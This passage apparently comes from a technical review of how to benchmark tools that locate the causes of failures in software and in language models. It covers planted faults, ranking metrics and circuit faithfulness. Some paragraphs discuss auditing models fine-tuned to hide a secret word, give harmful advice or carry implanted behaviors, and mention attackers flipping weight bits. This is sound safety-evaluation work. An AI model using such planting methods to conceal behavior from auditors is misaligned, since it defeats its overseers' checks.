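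They agreed less on the repair. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant wrote a correct fix that differed in concept from the original developers' fix. In one case, a user asked `find` for files less than two days old and got files exactly two days old. The function that read the minus sign also moved a pointer past it, so the second call to the function missed the sign. One correct fix restored the pointer after the first call, another gave the first call a copy of the pointer, and a third gave a copy to a different function. An evaluator who accepted only the lines changed in one of these fixes would mark down a tool that pointed to the lines changed in another.

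Passing the test was also weak evidence that a fix was correct. Of the 290 fixes, 97 percent passed the test that had previously failed, but only 63 percent were judged correct in a code review. Nineteen of the incorrect fixes treated only the symptom, for example by deleting the check that had reported the problem. An edit that stops a language model's unwanted answer could likewise leave the cause in place, so a successful edit shouldn't be used as the reference answer without further evidence.

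Böhme and colleagues studied only twelve people and two programs, but their results support basing the reference answer on an explanation of the failure and listing the locations of possible fixes separately.

### How planted faults can favor a tool

Since real faults take a lot of work to collect, software researchers often plant artificial ones. A tool makes a small change to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and records where it made the change. The altered version is called a mutant. Researchers can produce thousands of mutants with little effort, and they know exactly where the fault is in each one.

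Just and colleagues examined whether mutants can stand in for real faults when researchers compare sets of tests. They generated 230,000 mutants and checked whether the tests developers had added to expose real faults also caught mutants that the older tests had missed. The new tests did so for 73 percent of the real faults. For another 17 percent, the researchers could think of no small, general change that would produce a similar mutant, mostly because the original algorithm was wrong and the developers had rewritten it. They concluded that mutants are a reasonable substitute for real faults when comparing tests, but left open whether a localization tool that does well on mutants also does well on real faults.

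Pearson and colleagues answered that question. From earlier research, they collected ten claims that one localization technique was better than another. Most of the evidence for these claims came from artificial faults, and the few real faults came mainly from a single small numerical program. Pearson and colleagues rewrote all seven techniques on a common code base so that differences in results would reflect the methods and not their implementations.

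They also matched the artificial faults to the real ones. For each real fault, they took the repaired program and planted mutants only in the statements the developers had repaired, so the artificial faults were in the same places as the real ones and were run against the same tests. They removed mutants that no test could detect and real faults with no usable mutant, and stopped the computation after about 100,000 hours of processing time. This left 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones.

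The table lists the ten claims. Op2 and Barinel are spectrum-based formulas like Ochiai, while MUSE and Metallaxis are the mutation-based techniques.

| Earlier claim | On 2,995 artificial faults | On 310 real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai beats Tarantula | Confirmed, small effect | No significant difference |
| Barinel beats Ochiai | Reversed | No significant difference |
| Barinel beats Tarantula | Confirmed, negligible effect | No significant difference |
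| Op2 beats Ochiai | Confirmed, negligible effect | Reversed |
| Op2 beats Tarantula | Confirmed, small effect | No significant difference |
| DStar beats Ochiai | Confirmed, negligible effect | No significant difference |
| DStar beats Tarantula | Confirmed, small effect | No significant difference |
| Metallaxis beats Ochiai | Confirmed, negligible effect | Reversed |
| MUSE beats Op2 | Reversed | Reversed by a wide margin |
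| MUSE beats Tarantula | Reversed | Reversed by a wide margin |

Seven of the ten claims held on artificial faults, and none held on real ones. The smaller number of real faults doesn't explain this, because the differences between techniques on artificial faults remained significant when Pearson and colleagues averaged those results to match the 310 data points from real faults. They also found no relationship between the artificial and real results when they considered only single-line real faults, which most resemble mutants.

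The mutation-based techniques declined most from artificial to real faults, partly because of how they work. Suppose a researcher plants a fault by changing a + b to a − b. A mutation-based tool tries small changes to each statement, including changing a − b back to a + b. That change repairs the program, so every failing test passes and the statement gets a very high score. Hardly any real fault can be undone by one such change. Metallaxis had the best average of the seven techniques on artificial faults and the second worst on real ones, as measured by the EXAM score, which divides the fault's rank by the number of statements. A few very bad results worsened its average on real faults, but it ranked the fault higher than Ochiai did in 168 of the 310 real cases and lower in 124.

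The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose a researcher plants a failure by adding one direction to a layer's activations, then tests a tool that removes one direction at a time and checks whether the failure stops. The tool will probably succeed, because its search includes the exact reverse of the planted change. That success would be weak evidence that the tool can find a failure that arises from many weights during ordinary training. Planted faults are still useful as a first test, since there is little reason to expect a tool that misses an easy planted fault to do better on a natural one, but they are a poor basis for deciding which of two working tools is better.

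### Planted answers in language models

Researchers can plant an answer in a language model in several ways, and these differ in how much they reveal about the internal location.

Researchers get the most complete answer by training a model to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components. *InterpBench* (Gupta et al., 2024) provides a collection of such models. Suppose the algorithm counts the words in a sentence and then reports whether the count is odd or even, and the researchers assign the counting to component A. During training, they run the model on a four-word sentence but replace A's activation with its value from a seven-word sentence. They train the model to answer "odd", as the algorithm would if its count changed from four to seven. They also replace the activations of components that have no assigned step, and train the model to keep its answer unchanged. After training,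 the researchers know which components carry out each step and that the others have little effect.

The models in InterpBench have known computations, but they are small and perform their tasks correctly, so there is no failure to locate. An evaluator could create one by training a model to implement an algorithm with one wrong step, much like the median function with its fault in line 6. The location of the wrong step would be known, and ordinary inputs would sometimes reach it without causing a failure. The model's internal structure would still be tidier than that of a model trained in the ordinary way.

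A second approach is to damage a working model at a recorded place. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, studied faults in which failing hardware or an attacker flips one bit of a stored weight. They flipped bits in four layers of each of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tested whether their tool could find the damaged layer. Without an undamaged copy of the model, the tool raises and lowers each layer's contribution to the residual stream by up to 40 percent and adds up how much the loss changes at each setting. It then flags the layer with an unusually large total.

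The tool found the right layer in all eight cases and flagged no layer in an undamaged model. It also found both layers when the researchers damaged two at once. With an undamaged copy for comparison, it could identify the exact bit, although comparing the two sets of weights directly would then give the same answer less efficiently.

This is a real fault-localization test on a language model, and the reference answer identifies the exact bits that were changed. However, Karamat and colleagues selected the bits that matter most to the model's output, and a tool that looks for layers with a large effect on the loss is well suited to finding those. The damage was also extreme. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 61 percent to 3.2 percent, far below what guessing would achieve. Success on this test is therefore little evidence that a tool could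 find the fault in a model that works normally except for giving one kind of bad advice.

Researchers can also plant faults in the code that defines or trains a model. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, created 5,556 labeled training runs using seven models and nine tasks. The labels cover 12 categories of fault, such as faults in the attention mask, and 45 specific causes. Such labels are useful because some faults raise no error. In one real case, a software library merged three sets of attention weights into one but left the old sets in place. Fine-tuning then updated the old weights, which no longer affected the output. The run finished without an error and the loss fell, but the model's behavior didn't change. The benchmark's reference answers are mistakes in code, so it is better suited to testing tools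 that debug training programs than tools that rank neurons or latents.

The most common way to plant misbehavior is fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues trained models on bad advice, they knew what behavior they had trained and which data had produced it, but not which components carried it afterward. An evaluator can use such a model to check whether a tool describes the planted behavior correctly, but not whether it ranks the right component first. If a model has become sarcastic and a tool identifies a latent for sarcasm, the description is correct, but the latent could be a by-product rather than the cause.

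An evaluator could fine-tune the weights of only one layer, so that the change has a recorded location, as a flipped bit does. The resulting behavior might still depend on how later layers respond to the change, so the altered layer might not contain the whole mechanism.

| Planted answer | What the researcher knows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to follow an algorithm | Which component carries out each step | Whether ordinary models are organized this way |
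| Flipped bit | The damaged weight | How the damage spreads through later layers |
| Mistake in the code | The faulty part of the program | Which neurons or latents it affects |
| Fine-tuned behavior | The behavior and its training data | The components that produce it |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | The behavior and the altered layer | Which units in the layer matter, and what other layers add |

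Fine-tuned behaviors may also be too easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (October 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They measured the difference between the two versions' activations on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. The effect appeared in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including ones trained to believe false facts, give harmful advice or conceal a secret word.

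Minder and colleagues also gave the differences to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It did much better than agents that could only question the model. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, in which a model learns its narrow dataset too closely. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces.

A tool that compares activations could therefore appear to diagnose a planted behavior when it has only detected a trace present on every input. A natural failure might leave no such trace. Before testing any tool, an evaluator can check for this by repeating the comparison on unrelated text. If simply subtracting the activations reveals the planted behavior, the case is too easy to distinguish a good tool from a poor one. Mixing ordinary text into the training data makes the test fairer. Results on AuditBench,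 a set of models with implanted behaviors, also vary with the training method used to implant those behaviors.

### Starting from natural failures

Natural failures don't have these problems, but nobody knows their internal causes in advance. Tan and colleagues at least identified where each failure begins in the text, by finding the first wrong token and an alternative that leads to a correct answer. Their records show how reliable these labels are and how many failures they leave out.

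Language models agreed fairly well on which token was the first wrong one. At least two of the four models chose exactly the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. When Tan and colleagues counted tokens up to three places apart as a match, agreement rose to between 87 and 89 percent, and human annotators accepted 86 to 97 percent of those choices. Chance agreement would have been below 8 percent. These figures cover the benchmarks for coding, mathematics and following instructions.

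The main obstacle was finding an alternative token, which had to lead to a correct answer under the strict rule. No token met this rule for about two-thirds of the failures in instruction following and long agent tasks, and for more than a third of those in coding and mathematics, even when the researchers tried to supply one by hand. A small model may be unable to finish a task even after someone corrects its first mistake.

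Other failures were unusable because the annotators could not identify a first wrong token (43 percent of the coding failures), the answer never ended, or the model preferred the wrong token too weakly (13 percent of the mathematical failures). The reported exclusions don't exactly account for the overall share of usable failures, which ranged from 17.0 to 40.7 percent.

The remaining failures are not a random sample, because each had to have one turning point and be correctable with one token. This excludes failures that build up over many small errors and those where the model lacks the ability to do the task. The strict rule may be tighter than necessary. When Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis for 12 failures with three other plausible alternatives each, an average of 7.5 of the ten most influential input words stayed the same.

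In the usable cases, the attributions most often pointed to relevant words that had too little influence on the answer. Irrelevant words with too much influence were also common, particularly in coding and agent tasks. In most failures outside mathematics, the influence of the input words alone seemed enough to explain the mistake. Tracing the layers helped explain some of the others. For example, one model repeated a request and should then have answered it, but instead began copying the next instruction in the prompt. The evidence for the correct token was briefly stronger at layer 16, but several later layers then added more support for the wrong one.

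Deciding whether an attribution explains a failure takes some judgment. Two annotators sorted the cases independently and at first agreed on only 47 to 71 percent. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on coding cases rose to 88 percent. The categories became more consistent, but the annotators could still agree on a wrong explanation.

Tan and colleagues also ran a more direct check on 60 failures, hiding the highest-scoring words one after another until the model stopped preferring the wrong token. This worked every time and required hiding 1.7 words on average, whereas a simpler ranking based on gradients required 3.7 and failed in a few cases. The highlighted words therefore did affect the mistake. The check did not include a comparison with randomly chosen words, which would have shown how easily hiding any word changes the answer. Even with that comparison, it would identify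 words in the prompt but not the component responsible for the failure.

### Scoring against several correct answers

A failure may have more than one correct answer, so the evaluator needs a way to find and count the others. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that train neural networks. The faults are poor settings, such as a wrong learning rate or an unsuitable loss function. The benchmark has 25 planted faults and 9 real ones from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The real ones come from an earlier collection of 58, most of which the researchers could not reproduce or confirm as described.

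Every planted fault has one wrong setting, while seven of the nine real faults have several. Kim and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of the wrong settings that a tool reports, and precision, the share of the reported settings that are wrong. For one real fault, the reference answer lists the activation function, the loss function and the learning rate. A tool that reports the activation function and the number of training rounds would have a recall of one-third and a precision of one-half.

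The original fix is only one way to make such a program work. To find others, Kim and colleagues started from the faulty program and changed one setting at a time. Because training involves chance, they trained each new version ten times and averaged the results. They kept the best versions, changed another setting in each, and continued until they ran out of time. Any version that performed at least as well as the original fix became an additional reference answer. On average, this produced 69 alternatives for each planted fault they searched and 28 for each real one. They found none for four faults.

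Suppose the search found a version that works just as well with only a new activation function and more training rounds. The tool's two suggestions match this answer exactly, so its recall and precision both rise to 1 if the evaluator scores it against the closest acceptable answer. In the actual study, the best average recall among the existing tools rose from 0.31 with the original answers to 0.61 with the alternatives.

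Part of that increase reflects fairer scoring, but a longer list of acceptable answers also makes lucky guesses more likely. An evaluator who adds alternatives should score random suggestions against the same list. Making more suggestions can also raise recall, which doesn't penalize wrong ones. GPT-4 reached an average recall of 0.91 with five to ten suggestions per program.

A similar search inside a language model would try edits to many components and record the components where an edit restores good behavior. Some of these, like line 12 of the median function, would be places where a repair works but not faults. Gu and colleagues found little overlap between suspect neurons and good places for a correction, which suggests that a list of repair locations could differ considerably from a list of faults. An evaluator should keep the two lists separate and say which one a tool is supposed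 to find.

### What the evaluator has to record

Other researchers can interpret a tool's score only if they know how the evaluator made these decisions. The table shows what a record might contain for an invented test case, in which a researcher trains a model to recommend a fictional brand of tea whenever someone mentions a headache.

| Decision | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Origin of the failure | Planted by fine-tuning layer 12 only, with ordinary text mixed in |
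| Known part of the answer | The altered layer, but not the units in it that matter |
| Items to rank | All 24 layers |
| Condition for success | The tool names layer 12 |
| Acceptable repairs | Layers where an edit stops the recommendation, on a separate list |
| Items the tool cannot rank | Placed at the end of its list |
| Excluded cases | 30 of 200 headache prompts, because the model didn't mention the tea |
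| Check for an easy trace | Activation differences on unrelated text didn't reveal the brand |
| Access | The tool sees the fine-tuned model but not the original |
| Agreement | Two people classified the completions separately and agreed on 96 percent |

The entry on access matters because access to the original model can determine the whole result. A tool with the original model could subtract its weights from those of the altered model and find layer 12 immediately. Without the original, the tool has to infer the location from the altered model's behavior and activations, as it would for a failure that nobody planted.

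## Scoring a ranked list of suspects

An evaluator who knows the true fault can score a tool's list for one failure by finding the fault's rank in it. To score the tool over many failures, the evaluator has to combine the ranks into a summary, and the choice of summary can determine which tool looks better.

### The usual measures

The EXAM score is the fault's rank divided by the number of ranked elements, so lower is better. Pearson and colleagues illustrate it with a five-statement program whose faulty statement ranks third, for a score of 3/5, or 0.6. Some researchers count ranks from zero. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) divides the number of correct lines ranked above the fault by the number of lines minus one, which gives 2/4, or 0.5, for the same list.

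Top-N is the share of failures for which the true fault is among the first N items. Software researchers usually set N to 1, 3, 5 or 10. *MBFL-DKMR* (2025) uses no N above 5, citing a finding that 74 percent of developers do not look past the fifth item.

A fault's reciprocal rank is 1 divided by its rank, so first place gives 1 and tenth place gives 0.1. Mean reciprocal rank is the average over all failures, and it depends almost entirely on the top of the list. Moving a fault from second place to first adds 0.5 to its reciprocal rank, while moving it from 1,000th place to 100th adds only 0.009.

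Wasted effort is the number of correct elements that someone examines before reaching the fault. A fault in fifth place normally has a wasted effort of 4. If several elements are faulty, *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) doesn't count the other faulty ones, since examining them isn't a waste.

Mean average precision also suits failures with several faulty elements. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) defines the average precision for one failure as

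average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + n/rₙ) / n

where r₁ to rₙ are the places of the n faulty elements, from first to last. Suppose three attention heads together cause a failure, and a tool ranks them 2nd, 5th and 30th. The average precision is (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/30) / 3 = 0.33. A second tool that ranks them 3rd, 4th and 5th gets 0.48. The second tool wins on this measure because it finds all three heads early, but the first tool wins on reciprocal rank, which stops at the first correct item. With only one faulty element, the two measures are the same.

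### One comparison, two winners

Two hypothetical tools each rank 10,000 components for the same five failures. Tool A ranks the true fault at 1, 2, 400, 900 and 3,000, while Tool B ranks it at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The last column gives the expected result of a random order.

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.05 percent of cases |
| Top-100 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 percent of cases |
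| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Mean rank | 861 | 60 | 5,000.5 |
| Median rank | 400 | 60 | About 5,000 |
| Mean EXAM score | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.5 |

Tool A suits a person who will stop after reading five entries. Tool B suits a program that tests each component in turn, because that search takes longer the further down the list a fault appears. When OpenAI's researchers looked for latents that control misalignment, they shortlisted 1,000 and steered the model with each. The relevant measure for that procedure is Top-1,000, on which tool B finds all five faults and tool A finds four. Pearson and colleagues likewise treat the first ten places as the useful range for programmers and the first 200 as the useful range for automated repair.

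The same kind of reversal occurs with real tools. Zou and colleagues compared the mutation-based technique MUSE with the spectrum-based formula Ochiai on 357 real faults.

| Technique | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 | EXAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 24 | 44 | 58 | 68 | 0.304 |
| Ochiai | 16 | 81 | 111 | 156 | 0.033 |

A researcher who reported only Top-1 would recommend MUSE, although Ochiai ranked more than twice as many faults in the top ten. Zou and colleagues consider Top-N more meaningful than EXAM, because positions that nobody will inspect make up most of the list and dominate the average. The EXAM scores do show how badly MUSE ranks the faults it misses, which matters to anyone who intends to keep searching.

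Five failures are too few to settle a comparison. For Top-1, *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages* uses McNemar's exact test, which counts only the cases where one tool succeeds and the other fails. The invented Top-5 results contain two such cases, both favoring tool A. If the tools were equally good, two such cases would both favor the same tool half the time. At least six cases, all favoring the same tool, would be needed to bring that probability below 5 percent.

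### What chance would achieve

The EXAM score is misleading when the list is very long. A score of 0.001 means rank 5 among 5,000 statements, which a programmer could reach in minutes. The same score means rank 2,000 among two million latents, which would take more than 33 hours to reach at one latent description a minute.

EXAM scores can also improve without any improvement in the tool. If a researcher trains an autoencoder with twice as many latents, and the extra ones all rank below the fault, the score halves though the fault's rank is unchanged. A tool can also score well just by ranking active latents above inactive ones. If 2,000 of two million latents are active on a prompt and the fault is among them, placing those 2,000 first in random order gives an average EXAM score of 0.0005 without using any information about the cause. The random ranking used for comparison should therefore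 include only active components.

For a single fault among N components, a random order has these expected results:

- The average rank is (N + 1)/2, so the average EXAM score is close to 0.5.
- The Top-N success rate is the number of places inspected divided by the number of components.
- The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to one divided by the number of components.

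A random ranking of a model's 24 layers puts the right one in the top five 21 percent of the time and has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.16. Tool B scores only 0.02, but it ranks 10,000 components, so its result is much further above chance. Comparing Top-5 or reciprocal rank between a tool that ranks layers and one that ranks neurons is therefore meaningless unless each result is reported with its chance level.

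If 100 of 10,000 components count as correct, the first correct one in a random ranking appears at position 99 on average, and there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one appears in the top ten.

A ranking based on very few observed failures can be unreliable. In *The Impact of Rare Failures on Statistical Fault Localization*, Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski examined 395 real Java faults whose test suites contained an average of only two to four failing tests, depending on the project. With two failing tests, the statistical error in the estimated failure rate was about 70 percent of the rate itself. Ochiai tended to get worse EXAM scores when failures made up a smaller share of the tests. When the researchers combined the test suites of two faulty versions, the score stayed the same or improved in 35 of 40 cases. An evaluator comparing interpretability tools should therefore give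 each tool the same failing and passing completions, and report how many there were.

### Ties and missing faults

When several elements have the same score, their order within the tie is arbitrary. The evaluator could report the best and worst places the fault might occupy, as *FPA-FL* (2017) does, or use only the worst, as *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* does. Another common choice is the average place. In the median function, lines 1, 2 and 12 tied for places 4 to 6, so averaging would rank a fault in any of them 5th.

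The average place is too pessimistic when a tie contains more than one faulty element. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) gives an example in which three elements tie for places 8 to 10 and two of them are faulty. Their average place is 9, but a person who examines them in random order will probably find a fault sooner. For n tied elements, k of them faulty, the expected place of the first faulty one is

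first tied place + (n − k)/(k + 1)

which gives 8 + 1/3 = 8.33 here. Zou and colleagues used this expected place for their Top-N counts. Ochiai cannot separate statements that always run together, and they suggest this as a reason for its weak Top-1 result. A fault that ties with one correct statement for first place has an expected rank of 1.5 and doesn't count as a Top-1 success.

Ties could be much larger in a language model. Suppose a researcher applies Ochiai to 10,000 neurons, and 9,000 of them tie for places 101 to 9,100 because they are active in every run. A fault among them has a rank of 101 under the best-case rule, 9,100 under the worst-case rule and 4,600.5 on average. Under the best-case rule, even a tool that gives every neuron the same score would rank every fault first.

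Some tools return a short list that may not contain the fault. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages* assumes the unlisted items are then examined in random order, so on average the fault is found halfway through them. If a tool lists 100 of two million latents and misses the fault, the fault's expected rank is about one million. One such miss would dominate the mean rank even when averaged with a hundred successes, so the paper also reports how often the list contains the fault and how often it is empty.

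### Scores based on reproducing behavior

All of these measures require a known fault. Interpretability researchers seldom have one, so they usually score a ranking by how well its top components reproduce the model's behavior on their own. They keep those components as a circuit and replace the activations of everything else. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

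f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where m is the logit difference between the original answer and the answer to a second prompt. "Empty" means that every component has its activation replaced. In the invented Colosseum example, the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" was 4 in the intact model, and it would be −4 with every activation taken from the Louvre prompt. A circuit with a difference of 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. If the difference is 6, the faithfulness is 1.25, because the circuit favors "Rome" more strongly than the whole model does.

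Faithfulness depends on the circuit's size, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes and summarize the resulting curve in two ways:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.25 raises the CPR but worsens the CMD. CPR, on which Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6, is therefore suited to finding components that promote an answer. CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on a task, including how some components work against the answer. A developer might use CPR to find what promotes a harmful completion and CMD to check whether the explanation leaves out anything that normally restrains it.

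Large circuits dominate the CMD, as they do the CPR, because circuits with at least half of the connections take up half the width of the curve, while those with less than 1 percent take up about a hundredth. Suppose one method needs 1 percent of the connections to match the model, another needs 5 percent, and any smaller circuit from either method recovers nothing. Their CMD scores would be roughly 0.01 and 0.05, which look close even though the second method's explanation is five times as large.

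The random circuits that Mueller and colleagues include for comparison have CMD scores from 0.68 to 0.75. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored between 0.00 and 0.22 across eleven combinations of model and task, so it clearly finds connections that matter. A method that judges connections by the similarity of activations, without intervening, did worse than random on three of the eleven combinations.

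*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and got or tied for the highest CPR on all three combinations it entered. Another repeatedly resampled the training data and removed connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. It came within 0.01 of the lowest CMD on seven of its nine combinations, but on multiple-choice questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching. The third team traced whole paths through the model and did well on GPT-2 but poorly on a small Qwen model. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seemed to depend on the measure. Many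 entries are also missing, which makes an overall ranking even harder to justify.

The published CPR and CMD scores also come from different sets of circuits. When GPT-2 has to choose the right name, the averaging method has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. One set of circuits couldn't produce both scores, because if its faithfulness averaged 2.43 over all sizes, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, would be at least 1.43. Using different circuits is reasonable for a benchmark with two separate goals, but a developer receives one list, so a fair test of a debugging tool would apply every measure to that list.

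A second track of the competition tested whether a method can find a particular variable inside the model, such as the carried 1 in addition. The evaluator asks the model for 17 + 25 but replaces whatever the method identified as the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the method has found the right place, the answer should change from 42 to 32. One team improved on the previous best method by using nonlinear transformations of the activations, which raised average accuracy in the Llama model from 58 to 70 percent when the variable was a city's country. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible transformation can learn a variable that the model doesn't use. In the original benchmark, the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, which weakens the case that a ranked list of latents is easier to get right.

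### Reproducing a behavior and finding its cause

A circuit can reproduce a failure perfectly without showing which part is at fault. In the median function, lines 2, 3, 5, 6 and 12 are enough to produce the wrong answer on test t6. Line 1 isn't needed because line 6 overwrites its result. As a circuit, these five lines would have perfect faithfulness on that test, but only line 6 is faulty, and the score doesn't distinguish it from the other four.

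Programmers have long had a similar technique, dynamic slicing, which collects every statement that may have affected a failing result. A slice can contain the fault and still leave the programmer most of the search. The best slicing methods that Zou and colleagues tested ranked 84 of the 357 faults in the top ten, while Ochiai ranked 156 there.

Mueller and colleagues also built the benchmark from combinations of model and task in which the model generally performs well, and for the variable-finding track they removed every example the model got wrong. CPR and CMD therefore cannot show whether a method would rank the cause of a failure near the top.

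Mueller and colleagues came closer to testing this question with a model they had trained to use a known circuit, as in InterpBench. For this model, they report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Exact activation patching of each connection scored only 0.28, lower than the random ranking's 0.44, although it had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2's name task. This shows that good results in reproducing behavior don't guarantee a good ranking, but a single case involving different models doesn't prove that the two kinds of score conflict.

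Even a score of 0.81 leaves a lot of searching, because on average a true connection ranks below 19 percent of the false ones, or 190 out of every 1,000. An evaluator who knows the true circuit can and should also report Top-N.

### When faithfulness favors the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether faithfulness can at least identify the better of two circuits. They used ten models from InterpBench and four tasks for which researchers had already published circuits in pretrained language models. They compared only circuits of the same size, so neither could score higher by keeping more of the model.

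The researchers gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's on 100 prompts. The second score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts. On one task, which asks for a later year, they counted valid answers instead. They treated the second score as the criterion, and called a pair of circuits misranked when the one with the better faithfulness score had the worse second score.

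They first made circuits by swapping components in and out of the known ones, without using any discovery method. When they replaced the excluded signals with activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of the pairs on the four language-model tasks. When they used zeros instead, the rate on the year task rose from 4.4 to 53.4 percent.

They then compared 1,680 circuits, produced by running four discovery methods 30 times each on each of the 14 tasks. The misranking rates on the language-model tasks, with activations from other prompts as replacements, were as follows:

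| Discovery method | Pairs misranked |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9 percent |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4 percent |
| ACDC | 20.6 percent |
| A learned mask over connections | 13.2 percent |

Changing the faithfulness formula didn't solve the problem. Across the four methods, the rate was 18.0 percent for the original score and 16.4 percent for a score based on logit differences.

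Most of the mistakes were small. In the 959 misranked pairs behind the table, the median loss in held-out behavior was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs lost 5 points or more. The researchers tested each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Faithfulness is a poor guide when two circuits perform this similarly, but the table doesn't show that it often selects a much worse one. Larger losses were more common when the replacements were zeros, with 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs losing at least 5 points.

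Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model. Replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works, which may affect one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery results. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in held-out behavior, and the worse one scored better for faithfulness on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections.

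For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, ranging from 80 percent of the eligible groups down to 5 percent. If a selection corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts, they tested it on the second. At least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, a selection of the smallest size, typically 17 connections, was enough.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can change which circuit appears more faithful. The figure of 96 is less certain, because a close ranking is more likely to reverse by chance at least once in 50 attempts. The second set of prompts reduces this risk somewhat, but the researchers did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same procedure to pairs that were ranked correctly by faithfulness and count how often restoring signals made the ranking wrong.

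A more basic limitation is that the criterion is itself an intervention score. The researchers measured held-out behavior after replacing the signals excluded from the circuit with activations from other prompts, so the criterion is subject to the same distortion as the score it is used to judge. In the comparisons behind the table, both scores use the same kind of replacement, but they differ in the prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or final answers. Some of the higher misranking rates with zeros may reflect a mismatch between the replacements used for faithfulness and for the criterion.

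On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored better on average on held-out behavior than the circuit known to carry out the computation. The margins were small, and the discovered circuits may contain many of the same components. Even so, someone choosing by that measure would often have preferred another circuit to the known one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they establish a failure to rank circuits by behavior, and that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism.

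They therefore found that two reasonable intervention scores often disagree about which of two similar circuits is better. This undermines conclusions based on narrow leads, such as a CMD of 0.02 against 0.03. It doesn't show how often faithfulness selects the wrong cause, which would require comparing the circuits with a known fault.

### Numbers to report

Someone who tests a debugging tool for language models should publish the rank of the true fault in every case, along with the number of components ranked and the number active. Other researchers can then calculate any measure they prefer. For the summary, these numbers would cover the main uses:

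- Top-1, Top-5 and Top-10, for a person reading the list.
- Top-N with N set to the number of components that the developers can afford to test, for an automated search.
- The median rank and the mean wasted effort, since a large gap between them reveals a few very bad misses.
- Mean average precision, if a failure has several faulty components.
- The share of cases in which the fault is missing from the list, and the expected, best and worst ranks where there are ties.
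- The result of a random order of the active components on each of these measures.
- For two tools, a comparison on the same failures, with the size of the difference and a paired significance test.

EXAM is optional if these numbers are present, but if included, it should always be reported with the length of the list. Faithfulness should go in a separate table. It should be measured at a few small circuit sizes, with at least two kinds of replacement, and compared with that of random circuits of the same sizes.

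## When the suspected component is active and nothing goes wrong

The component behind a model's failures may also be active when the model produces harmless text. Similarly, a software test can execute a fault and still pass, which researchers call coincidental correctness. Formulas such as Ochiai count every such test as evidence that the faulty line is correct.

### Weak and strong forms

A coincidentally correct test reaches the fault but still produces the correct output. Abou Assi and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the weak form, the program's state stays correct. In the strong form, the state becomes incorrect, but the error disappears before it reaches the output.

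Test t1 of the median function is an example of the weak form. Line 6 sets m to y when it should set it to x, but x and y are both 3 in that test, so m gets the right value anyway. The passing test still lowers the line's Tarantula score. Without t1, only the failing test would execute line 6, and the score would be 1.0 instead of 0.833.

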